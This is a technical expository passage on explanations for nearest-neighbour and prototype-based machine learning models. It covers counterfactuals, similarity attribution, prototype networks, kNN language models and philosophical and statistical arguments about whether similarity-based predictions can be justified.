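An optimal counterfactual can still be bad advice. The drinker's counterfactual was 4.89 units at 71.5 kg, which is 0.068 units per kg, well above the limit of 0.057. The closest person who really is under the limit has drunk 4.24 units and weighs 74.3 kg, and is 0.88 away, almost five times as far as the counterfactual.

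The explanation is faithful, since the 1-NN model does output "under" just beyond that point, but the model is wrong there. A counterfactual shows what would change the model's output, which may not change the real outcome. The model makes the same mistake at 5 units and 73 kg, where it outputs "under" between two stretches of "over". A person who got under the limit by gaining 3 kg would not go back over it by gaining a few more.

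The search also makes this problem worse. It looks for the point on the model's decision boundary closest to the query, so if the model wrongly gives some nearby inputs the other label, the search is likely to find them.

Changing the settings does not help much here. The model outputs "under" for every row of this table, with the boundary points again needing a tiny step further, but only C is really under the limit:

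| Counterfactual | Units | Weight (kg) | Distance from drinker | Units ÷ kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1, closest | 4.89 | 71.5 | 0.19 | 0.068 |
| k = 1, only weight changes | 5.00 | 72.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 |
| k = 1, only units change | 4.69 | 70.0 | 0.31 | 0.067 |
| k = 3, closest | 4.27 | 68.5 | 0.75 | 0.062 |
| k = 1, nearest unlike neighbour (C) | 4.00 | 75.0 | 1.12 | 0.053 |

With k = 3, the counterfactual even lowers the drinker's weight by 1.5 kg, although a lower weight makes a person more likely to be over the limit.

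More stored cases would bring the model's boundary closer to the true one. How much the remaining error matters depends on who makes the decision. If a bank rejects everyone the model labels "reject", an applicant wants to know what would change the model's output, even if the model misjudges the risk. The error matters more for the driver, because the police will rely on a test of the driver's blood rather than the model's output.

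Sufficient reasons can mislead in the same way. Under the city-block distance, "drank 5 units" guarantees that the model outputs "over" at any weight, but a 100 kg person who has drunk 5 units has a ratio of 0.050 and is under the limit.

### Plausible and possible changes

Researchers usually want a counterfactual to be more than just close to the original case. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also lists sparsity (few features change), plausibility (the new values resemble real cases of the target class) and actionability (the person can make the change).

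The closest counterfactual is often implausible, because it lies right on the boundary between the labels, where there may be no real cases nearby. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) objects that computed counterfactuals need not correspond to any realistic training case, and uses the nearest unlike neighbour instead. In the drinker's case, this neighbour is a real person who was under the limit, but is six times as far away and differs in both features. A compromise is to copy values from the unlike neighbour into the query one at a time until the label changes. Here, copying C's 4 units changes the label without changing the other feature. The result, 4 units at 70 kg, is still just over the true limit.

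Contardo and colleagues make counterfactuals actionable by limiting what may change. Some features, such as sex at birth, must stay fixed, and others, such as age, can only increase. If the drinker asks on the way home from the pub, the weight is fixed and the number of units can only go up. An explanation that ignored these limits would only help the drinker plan another evening. The 1-NN model outputs "over" for 70 kg and any number of units from 5 upwards, so no counterfactual meets the limits. The drinker should be told that nothing they can do now would change the output. Time would lower the blood alcohol, but this model has no feature for it.

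Unrealistic inputs are also a problem for sufficient reasons, which must hold for every possible combination of the remaining features, including images of random dots that no camera would produce. Sufficient reasons can therefore grow too long to be useful. *Unifying Formal Explanations* describes a shift towards probabilistic versions, which only have to keep the output the same for most combinations. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) instead defines sufficient conditions on a neural network's internal representation of an image.

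### When the stored cases change

A person may need months to act on a counterfactual, and the model may change before they finish. In k-NN, deleting a record takes effect at once. If C asks for their record to be removed, the 1-NN model outputs "over" for 4.89 units at 71.5 kg, so following that advice exactly no longer changes the answer. The closest counterfactual is now 4.18 units at 73 kg, more than four times as far from the drinker as the original one.

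Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, distinguish these two effects. *Outcome instability* measures how much the model's output for the old advice changes, and *action instability* measures how far the advice itself moves. In their tests on linear models and neural networks, removing as few as two training points invalidated up to 95% of the advice. This is a worst case, because they searched for the most damaging points to remove. k-NN is less exposed to damage on that scale, because a deletion can change the output only for inputs that had the deleted case among their k nearest neighbours. But the closest counterfactual sits on the boundary, so a deletion that shifts the boundary even slightly at that point can invalidate it.

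One remedy is to aim for a point well inside the region with the wanted label. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026) does this by shrinking the target region before looking for the closest point. It applies this to a clustering method that assigns each input to the nearest cluster centre, which produces straight-sided regions like those of 1-NN. If C's region shrinks to half its width around C, the drinker's counterfactual moves to 4.50 units and 73.7 kg, at a distance of 0.62. The new counterfactual is safer against small changes in the data, but it still depends on C's record and, at 0.061, is over the true limit.

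Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured what this kind of safety costs. They generated counterfactuals for neural networks on four datasets and tested them after eight kinds of change to the model, including random deletions, altered labels and retraining from a new starting point. These are the averages for HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit:

| Method | Advice still valid after the change | Average distance |
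| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard method (Wachter) | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 0.959 |

RobX checks whether small random changes to a counterfactual leave its label stable. If not, it moves the counterfactual towards a training case that passes the check. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, RobX's counterfactuals were only slightly further from the original case than the nearest-neighbour baseline's, and much more reliable. The check would be easy to apply to k-NN because it needs only the model's outputs near the proposed point, but Kostrzewa and Zięba did not try this. They also found that mathematical guarantees may cover the wrong kind of change. On breast cancer data, one method's counterfactuals survived 94% of small changes to the network's parameters but only 11% of retrainings from a new starting point.

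Ignatiev and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee, which covers a whole region of inputs for a fixed model. Their explanations specify which features must take new values, which must stay the same and which are free to vary. For the drinker with k = 1, one explanation is "drink 3 units, and the output will be 'under' at any weight from 57 to 132 kg". Drinking 3 units is a much larger change than drinking 4.89. The explanation also happens to hold in the real world, because under the true rule 3 units keeps anyone over 53 kg under the limit.

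## Explanations when a neural network measures similarity

The distance formula for the drinkers uses two columns that anyone can read. Photographs and passages of text have no such columns, and comparing photographs pixel by pixel works badly, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes most of the pixels. Developers therefore usually pass every input through a trained neural network and compare the resulting embeddings. With φ(x) as the embedding of input x, a common measure is the cosine similarity

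$$s(x, x') = \frac{\varphi(x) \cdot \varphi(x')}{\lVert \varphi(x) \rVert \, \lVert \varphi(x') \rVert}$$

It equals 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The rest of k-NN is unchanged.

### Readable cases, unreadable distances

Suppose a network turned each drinker into a single number, units divided by weight. The original formula wrongly labels the 68 kg person who drank 4 units "under". That person's number is 0.0588, so the closest stored case is now D (0.0595) instead of C (0.0533), and 1-NN correctly outputs "over".

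The embedding improves the prediction because it keeps what decides the label and discards the rest, but it makes the explanation worse. The system would show D as the most similar case, although D weighs 16 kg more than the query and drank one unit more, while C drank the same 4 units as the query and weighs only 7 kg more. Both records are easy to read, but someone who doesn't know that the network divides one column by the other can't tell why D is closer.

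A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually nobody can state a formula for even one of them. People can still inspect the stored cases, their labels and the vote as easily as in plain k-NN, but nobody can explain the distance function.

In return, the predictions are good. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes the standard test on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network is *frozen*, meaning it gets no further training for the task. It turns each photograph into an embedding, and the computer finds the query's k nearest training photographs by cosine similarity. Each neighbour votes for its own class. A neighbour with similarity s gets a vote proportional to $e^{s/0.07}$, so a neighbour at 0.80 counts 2.7 times as much as one at 0.73. The class with the largest total is the prediction.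 The test reports the accuracy for the best of five values of k, which slightly overstates how well k-NN performs.

*C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) reports a k-NN accuracy of 86.59% on ImageNet for the network C-RADIOv4-H. The largest version of DINOv3, which has more than ten times as many parameters, reached 85.42%. C-RADIOv4-H reached only 83.09% when it classified the photographs by comparing them with written class names instead of stored photographs.

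Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) points out that ImageNet has separate classes for space bars and computer keyboards, although a space bar usually appears in a photograph as part of a keyboard. It also finds that choosing k-NN settings separately for each class can raise a class's accuracy by up to 20%.

### Neighbours at every layer

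Yadav and Chaudhuri had to choose one layer of a network in which to look for neighbours. Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel (2018) introduced in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, uses every layer. The developer stores each layer's output for every training example. When a query arrives, the computer runs it through the network and finds, at each layer, the k training examples with the closest representations. For each candidate label j, it then counts the neighbours that have some other label:

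$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\big|$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ holds the labels of the k neighbours at layer λ.

The count is hard to interpret by itself, because neighbours disagree more on hard datasets than on easy ones. The method compares it with the counts for a calibration set of labelled examples that the network did not train on. The value $p_j$ is the share of calibration examples whose count, for their true label, is at least as high as the query's count for j. The method outputs the label with the highest $p_j$, and this value is the output's *credibility*. The output's *confidence* is 1 minus the second-highest $p_j$.

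Suppose a network has three layers and k = 5. Of a digit's 15 neighbours, 12 are fours and 3 are nines, so the number of neighbours with a different label is 3 for "four" and 12 for "nine". If 40 of 100 calibration images have a count of 3 or more and two have a count of 12 or more, the output is "four", with a credibility of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.98. The credibility means that 60% of the calibration images had a lower count than this one, not that "four" has a 40% chance of being right.

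Papernot and McDaniel tested the method with k = 75. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network: 99.1% against 99.2% on MNIST, 90.9% against 90.6% on photographs of house numbers, and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. Credibility was low on unfamiliar inputs, as it should be. When the digit network received pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the network's own probability for its chosen digit averaged 33%. When the house-number network received photographs of animals and vehicles, the averages were 15% and 52%. Part of this second gap reflects a difference in scale, because credibility is also often low on ordinary house numbers. Several of the images where the method disagreed with the dataset's label at high credibility were mislabelled, such as a four labelled as a nine.

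Deep k-NN did less well against deliberate attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the network fail. One attack cut the ordinary network's accuracy on MNIST to 0.7%, and deep k-NN raised it only to 16.8%. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) describes the hope that such images will at least have low credibility and so be easy to detect.

Papernot and McDaniel also used the neighbours to examine a known mistake. A popular network labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images with that label showed seven black and three white basketball players. When they cropped the ball out, the label changed to "racket", and the neighbours were all white tennis players, often dressed in white and with a hand in the air. Like Obama in the photograph, the basketball players have a ball and a similar pose, often wear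 white, and are mostly black. The neighbours alone are not enough to determine which of these features the network used. The evidence that the ball mattered is that the label changed when it was cropped out.

### Why two inputs match

Another approach is to explain the similarity score itself. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) notes that a similarity score arises from interactions between the features of two inputs. For example, a wheel in one photograph raises the score only if something in the other photograph matches it. The explanation therefore has to score pairs of features, whereas ordinary feature attribution scores the features of one input.

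A similarity score is easy to split among pairs of features, one from each input, when the embedding is linear. Suppose the embedding is the single number $x_1 + 2x_2$ and similarity is the product of the two embeddings. The inputs (3, 1) and (2, 2) have embeddings 3 + 2 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, so their similarity is 30. Multiplying out (3 + 2)(2 + 4) gives 3×2 + 3×4 + 2×2 + 2×4 = 6 + 12 + 4 + 8. The largest share, 12, comes from the first feature of (3, 1) paired with the second feature of (2, 2).

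BiLRP, from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* by Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), extends this to deep networks. For each of the h numbers in the embedding, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to trace the number back to the features of each input. It then multiplies the two sets of scores and adds up the results:

$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \text{LRP}(\varphi_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(\varphi_m, x')$$

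The symbol ⊗ means that every score for the first input is multiplied by every score for the second. In a standard type of network without constant terms, the pair scores add up exactly to the dot product of the embeddings. The method needs 2h runs of LRP, so Eberle and colleagues compressed each embedding to 100 numbers. Two images of 128 × 128 pixels have 268 million pixel pairs, so the display groups pixels into patches.

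To check the scores against a known answer, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP identified the matching pairs more accurately than three simpler methods.

They then applied it to photographs and a widely used image network, VGG-16. The network matched two birds by their eyes and two planes by their fronts, as one would expect. In another pair, it matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. One high score came from a small white calf at the edge of one photograph, but a person who saw only that pair would have attributed the score to the large animal in each photograph without noticing the mistake.

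The explanations can also help developers choose between similarity measures. When comparing scanned astronomical tables from early textbooks, VGG-16 did not distinguish between different pairs of digits and gave some weight to the tables' borders. A network that Eberle and colleagues designed for the task matched the right digits. They could see this difference from a single pair of tables.

Even a perfect explanation of one similarity score doesn't explain the vote, which depends on one neighbour scoring higher than another. For each query feature, one can add up its scores with each neighbour and subtract one total from the other. This comes closer to explaining the vote, but the reader no longer sees what each feature matched.

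Several later methods also score pairs. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes integrated Jacobians, which multiply two matrices, as BiLRP does, but build them from gradients averaged along a path of inputs. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) masks different combinations of image parts and caption words, and scores the parts and words individually and in pairs.

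Like the maps that Colin and colleagues tested, a map of matching patches shows only where the network found something. SANE, which Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) presented in *Why do These Match?*, adds a word. If a shop's model matches a ring with a necklace, highlighting the whole necklace tells a customer little, while "golden" is informative. SANE hides random regions of one image and records how far the similarity falls, which gives a map of the important regions. It then ranks the possible words by

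$$e = \phi_1 \hat{a} + \phi_2 \cos(m, n) + \phi_3 \, \text{TCAV}$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the confidence that the attribute is present, and cos(m, n) measures how well the attribute's location n fits the map m. TCAV measures how much the attribute matters to the similarity model in general.

To test the attributes SANE chose, Plummer and colleagues replaced the query image with similar images that lacked the chosen attribute. On photographs of animals, the similarity score fell by 24.1% when SANE chose the attribute and by 8.5% when it was chosen at random. TCAV alone, which ranks the attributes the same way for every pair of images, produced a fall of 22.0%, so most of the gain over random choice on animals came from knowing which attributes generally affect the model's scores. When people guessed which of two animals the model would match with a third, seeing the attributes raised their accuracy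 from 42% to 61%.

SANE needs a list of attributes in advance. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by extracting concepts from the network's own representations. It also explains what a whole group of images has in common. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) instead changes the similarity measure, computing it from the features two objects share and the features only one of them has. This follows a psychological theory of how people judge similarity. These features are learned too, so a person still has to work out what each one means.

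### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet, which *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced, compares parts of an image with a fixed set of learned prototypes. Each prototype is the embedding of a patch from a training image, such as the head of an albatross. The network makes a prediction in four steps:

1. It turns the image into a grid of patch embeddings $z_l$, for example 7 × 7.
2. It measures the distance d from every patch to every prototype $p_j$ and converts it into a similarity, $\log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2 and a patch at distance 1 scores 0.69.
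3. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, called the prototype's *activation*.
4. It multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds them up for each class. The class with the highest total is the output.

The explanation shows the most activated prototypes beside the parts of the image that matched them. The network uses these comparisons to calculate its prediction, unlike neighbours looked up afterwards.

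Its successors change individual steps. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes and subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the whole image, so a prototype that matches the background everywhere scores low. TesNet uses cosine similarity. According to *xAI-CV* (2025), PIP-Net learns to score patches directly, and the highest-scoring patches in the training set become the prototypes.

*This Looks Like That* reports that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, which is evidence that the prototypes are coherent. But the stripes may also share a texture, an angle or a degree of blur, and the picture doesn't show which of these features raised the similarity score.

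People judge a "this looks like that" explanation by eye, but the network measures similarity by distance in its embedding, and the two can differ. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that specially designed noise and JPEG compression artefacts led ProtoPNet to incoherent decisions. People pay little attention to such artefacts when they compare two birds, but the network's distances depended on them.

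### How many scores fix the prediction

A prototype explanation can also mislead by leaving things out. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) don't score prototype methods on completeness, because they consider the explanation equivalent to the model itself. That equivalence holds for the full set of activations and weights, but a display usually shows only about ten of them.

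Soria and colleagues illustrate the gap with a network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

"Royal" wins by 115 to 47. If the display shows only the top prototype, the explanation is that the image contains a royal beak with a score of 8. The same explanation would fit an image with the same royal beak score, but 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch, which the model would classify as "emperor" by 137 to 115.

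An *abductive latent explanation* is a set of similarity scores that rules this out. It is a sufficient reason that fixes scores in the embedding instead of features of the input. Formally, a set $\mathcal{E}$ explains the label c of an image v if

$$\forall x: \quad \phi_{\mathcal{E}}(f(x), f(v)) \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

Here f(x) is the grid of patch embeddings and κ(x) is the predicted label. The condition $\phi_{\mathcal{E}}$ is that the scores of x lie within the limits that $\mathcal{E}$ sets.

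The simplest way to find such a set is to add prototypes in order of activation until no other label can win. For the penguin, two are enough. The royal beak scored 8 and the neck patch 3, so the reader can infer that every other activation is between 0 and 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor beak and the black back score 3 and the crest scores 0, and "royal" still wins by 95 to 81. The neck patch is evidence for the other species, but the explanation needs it because its score is the upper limit for the activations the reader isn't shown.

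Two other methods use geometry. The first uses the triangle inequality. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. The second method gives tighter limits by combining several distances. If a patch is 3 from one prototype and 4 from another, and the two prototypes are 5 apart, the patch must lie within 2.4 of a point that the computer can calculate. Both methods add patch-prototype pairs until the label is certain, then remove any pair that isn't needed to keep it certain.

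Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. These are the average explanation sizes:

| Dataset | Prototypes, correct | Prototypes, incorrect | Pairs (triangle), correct | Pairs (triangle), incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
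| Oxford Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Oxford Pet | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

On every dataset except MNIST, the average explanation needs more than ten prototypes. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual explanations are misleading for these models. The averages for birds and flowers support this strongly, but the average of 12.3 for correctly labelled cars does not, because ten prototypes may well be enough for many of those cars. As with other sufficient reasons, allowing for unrealistic inputs may also make the explanations longer than necessary.

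Wrong predictions needed larger explanations than correct ones on all six datasets where the model made errors. With the triangle method, the wrongly labelled birds and pets needed every available pair. Soria and colleagues say the same of the flowers, but their figure of 973.5 is far below the 16,320 pairs that ten prototypes per class would give. They suggest treating a large explanation as a warning that the prediction may be wrong. This would work much better for cars, where the average number of prototypes rises from 12 for correct predictions to 141 for wrong ones, than for CIFAR-100, where it rises from 868 to 941.

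An explanation with a guarantee is therefore often too long to read, since few people would check 217 comparisons to learn why a model classified a bird as a warbler.

### Repairs tried since

One remedy is to build networks for which a short explanation is enough. In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) adapted their methods to other prototype networks and trained new models on three of the datasets. The table gives the smallest average number of prototypes that guaranteed the output:

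| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 103 | 30 | 18 |

PIP-Net does well because most of its weights are zero and none are negative. The prototypes with a nonzero weight for the predicted class give that class's exact score, and no activation can exceed 1, which limits the scores of the other classes. PIP-Net was 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points less accurate than ProtoPNet. Its explanation length for birds averages 18 with a standard deviation of 38, so a few birds must need very long explanations while many need fewer than 18.

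Soria and colleagues write that PIP-Net had the smallest explanations on every dataset. But on the pets dataset, TesNet was the most accurate network and needed only 4.4% of its prototypes, or about 16 if it had ten per breed.

In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) try to make the matches more convincing. Their network uses whole training images as prototypes. It repeatedly combines the query's embedding with those of the stored images that resemble it, then uses the result to predict the label and reconstruct the query. The explanation shows the stored images that were most active. Because these images also help to reconstruct the query, they should share more with it than its label.

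Kim and Ha tested this by training a network on broad labels and checking whether the prototypes also matched the query's narrower category, which the network had never seen. Their network scored about twice as high as an earlier prototype network. The prototypes were also 17% more similar to the query on two computed measures of visual similarity. No people judged the explanations in these tests, and showing a whole image doesn't identify which part of it mattered.

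*ProtoSSL*, by Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), works mainly on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It first learns recurring patterns from unlabelled recordings, then assigns them to diagnoses and replaces each pattern with the closest real training example. Human evaluators rated these prototypes more highly than ones learned directly from labels. Neither repair addresses the length problem, since the guarantee can still require 200 prototypes even if each one looks exactly like the query.

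### Language models that look up examples

A language model predicts the next word of a text, and it can use neighbours to do so. In kNN-LM, which Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2019, the stored cases come from a large body of text. Each entry pairs the embedding of a passage with the word that followed it. To continue a new text, the program finds the k passages with the closest embeddings and gives each one's next word a vote of $e^{-d}$. It scales the votes to a sum of 1 and mixes them with the model's own probabilities:

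$$p(w \mid x) = \lambda \, p_{\text{kNN}}(w \mid x) + (1 - \lambda) \, p_{\text{LM}}(w \mid x)$$

Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is". The model alone gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.50 and "Canberra" 0.30, while the stored passages give "Sydney" 0.10 and "Canberra" 0.90. With λ = 0.25, "Canberra" gets 0.225 + 0.225 = 0.45 and "Sydney" gets 0.025 + 0.375 = 0.40, so the stored passages change the answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra".

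Half of the probability of "Canberra" comes from the store. The program can divide that half among individual passages, because their votes add up, and a reader can open each passage at its source. The other half comes from the network's parameters and has no source a reader can open. The network also produced the embeddings that determined which passages were nearest, so even the traceable half depends on distances that are unexplained.

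On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the store reduced the model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

Shufan Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that this gain did not carry over to generating text. The text kNN-LM produced was no better than that of the model alone, by automatic measures or in people's judgement. The store helped predict only a minority of words, and it became less reliable as the program continued its own text. In the same year, Frank Xu, Uri Alon and Graham Neubig got some of the same gain by changing an ordinary language model, without any store, so the retrieved passages are not the whole reason for the improvement.

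Shangyi Geng, Wenting Zhao and Alexander Rush found in 2024 that kNN-LM did well on tasks that depend on memory or recognising patterns but poorly on tasks that require reasoning. It could fail even when the search returned all the right information. This fits how the vote works, because a stored passage can vote only for the word that followed it. If two passages together imply an answer but neither contains it, they give that answer no votes.

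Some newer systems do not give each retrieved example a separate vote. DeepMind's RETRO feeds the retrieved passages into the network, which can combine them with one another and with what it learned in training. This lets the network use the passages more flexibly, but no share of the output belongs to a particular passage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training texts by their similarity to the model's input and output, using the model's own representations. It does not claim that these texts influenced the output. Yadav and Chaudhuri tested for influence by retraining.

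## Why a correct answer may come without a checkable reason

Unexplained embeddings make it hard to see why two inputs are close, but a readable distance formula does not solve the whole problem. Anyone can read the drink-drive formula and the records of A, B and C, and still have no way to confirm from them that the 70 kg drinker is over the limit. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

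1. The model outputs "over" because most of the nearest stored cases have that label.
2. Similarity to those cases supports the label only if they resemble the query in the respects that determine the label.
3. The developer chose the distance function because it predicted well, not because somebody had shown that it measures those respects.
4. A list of neighbours can therefore be a faithful explanation of a true output and still give a person no means of confirming it.

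The first premise just describes k-NN, but people can dispute the other two and whether anyone needs the missing kind of reason. The main exception is an a fortiori case such as D, where a person knows which way every feature counts.

### Similar in which respects

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the classic case for the second premise in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker compares the bags by shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passengers care about destination and owner. There is no answer to which bags are most alike until somebody says which properties count.

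One of the seven strictures is that the principle that similar cases turn out similarly can't be used to predict what will happen, because any outcome will resemble the past in some way. The drinker's result will resemble A's and B's if the drinker is over the limit, and C's if not.

Satosi Watanabe, a physicist, gave the point a mathematical form in the 1960s with his *ugly duckling theorem*. It treats any way of picking out some of the objects as a property. Three objects have 2³ = 8 properties, and for A, B and C all eight have simple descriptions:

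| Property | Who has it |
| --- | --- |
| Drank nothing | nobody |
| Weighs less than 65 kg | A |
| Drank more than 5 units | B |
| Drank fewer than 5 units | C |
| Drank at least 5 units | A, B |
| Drank at most 5 units | A, C |
| Weighs at least 70 kg | B, C |
| Drank something | A, B, C |

A and B share two properties, "drank at least 5 units" and "drank something". A and C also share two, and so do B and C. With n objects, every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because each of the other n − 2 objects can have the property or lack it. So if all properties count equally, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

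Nobody counts all properties equally, and with more objects most properties are too contrived to have a name. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that the weights must come from something other than the count. The psychologists Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner replied to Goodman in 1993 that people's judgements of similarity are not arbitrary, because comparing two things narrows down which respects are relevant. That may be true of people, but a distance formula compares every pair in the same respects.

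k-NN does escape one of Goodman's charges. "Similar" is not an empty word in the drink-drive model, because the formula fixes which features count and how much. The open question is whether those are the right respects in the right proportions.

### How developers choose a distance

A common way to set such proportions is to predict each stored case from the others and keep the formula that gets the most right. Suppose the developer of the drink-drive model compares two formulas, one that divides kilograms by 10 and one that divides them by 100:

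| | Kilograms ÷ 10 | Kilograms ÷ 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored cases predicted correctly, k = 1 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Stored cases predicted correctly, k = 3 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 3-NN vote for 5 units, 70 kg (really over) | over, 2 to 1 | over, 3 to 0 |
| 3-NN vote for 5 units, 100 kg (really under) | under, 2 to 1 | over, 2 to 1 |

The formula that almost ignores body weight does better on the test. With it, the 70 kg drinker would get the right answer by a unanimous vote, and would probably find that answer more convincing than before. Yet the formula is worse, and it gives the 100 kg drinker the wrong answer.

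Six cases are far too few for such a test, and with a few thousand the developer would find that weight matters. Accuracy on new cases is evidence that a distance function has picked up something relevant, but it may be a feature that only happens to correlate with the label. For example, if one pub sells unusually strong beer, a column recording the pub will predict well until the pub changes its supplier.

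Some developers start from knowledge of the subject. Alcohol spreads through the water in the body, so a pharmacologist would compare people by units per kilogram and could defend that choice. The third premise is then false, and a person can examine the reason for the choice of neighbours. The argument applies to models whose developers chose how to compare cases by accuracy alone.

### Reliability without reasons

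The most serious reply is that all three premises are true but don't matter. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't give reasons. On this view, the model only needs to be usually right, and there are several ways to establish that.

The oldest is Cover and Hart's theorem of 1967. Let R* be the error rate of the best possible classifier that uses the same features. As the number of stored cases grows without limit, the error rate R of 1-NN with two labels satisfies

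$$R^* \le R \le 2R^*(1 - R^*)$$

With unlimited data, the nearest case has practically the same features as the query. Suppose 90% of people with those features are over the limit. The best classifier always predicts "over" for them and is wrong 10% of the time. 1-NN copies the label of one such person, so it is wrong when that label differs from the query's true label, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

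In this limit it makes no difference whether the formula divides kilograms by 10 or by 100, since the neighbour matches the query on every feature the model has. The theorem therefore partly answers Goodman, but only for those features, because leaving out a relevant one raises R* itself.

No one has unlimited data. A textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David (2014) gives a version for n stored cases and d features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

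$$\text{expected error} \le 2R^* + 4c\sqrt{d}\; n^{-1/(d+1)}$$

The constant c limits how quickly the probability of a label can change as the features change. With c = 1, reducing the last term to 0.05 requires about 1.4 million stored cases for two features and more than 10²⁶ for ten. This is a worst case. k-NN often does well with far less data, but then the evidence for that has to come from tests.

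*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, has the model output a set of labels instead of one and gives a guarantee for any number of cases. The developer holds back some labelled cases, say 99, and scores how badly each fits its own label. One possible score is the distance to the nearest stored case with that label, divided by the distance to the nearest with any other label. For a new query, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. If the query and the held-back cases come from the same source, the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time, whatever the distance function.

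For the 70 kg drinker, "over" scores 0.80 / 1.12 = 0.71 and "under" scores 1.40. If the cut-off is 1.5, the set contains both labels. For the 68 kg person who drank 4 units, whom the model wrongly labels "under", "under" scores 0.60 and "over" scores 1.67. The set contains only "under", because 1.67 is above the cut-off. The guarantee allows up to 5% of sets to miss the true label, but nothing in a set shows whether it is one of them.

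The 95% is also an average over people. It could be 99% for four fifths of drinkers and 79% for the rest. A developer can calibrate separately for groups named in advance, such as people over 90 kg, if there are enough cases in each. Guaranteeing coverage for each individual is impossible in general. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that, when predicting numbers from continuous features, no method can both guarantee coverage at every point and give useful ranges without assumptions about the data.

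A *trust score*, which Heinrich Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives each prediction its own number. After removing outlying training cases, it divides the distance to the nearest case with another label by the distance to the nearest case with the predicted label. In their tests on data with few or moderately many features, predictions with high scores were more often right, and a high score identified correct predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. But a wrong prediction can still score higher than a correct one. Without the removal step, which makes little sense for six cases, the wrongly labelled 68 kg person scores 1.67, while the correctly labelled 70 kg drinker scores 1.40. The score also uses the same distance measure as the model, so it can't reveal a mistake caused by that measure.

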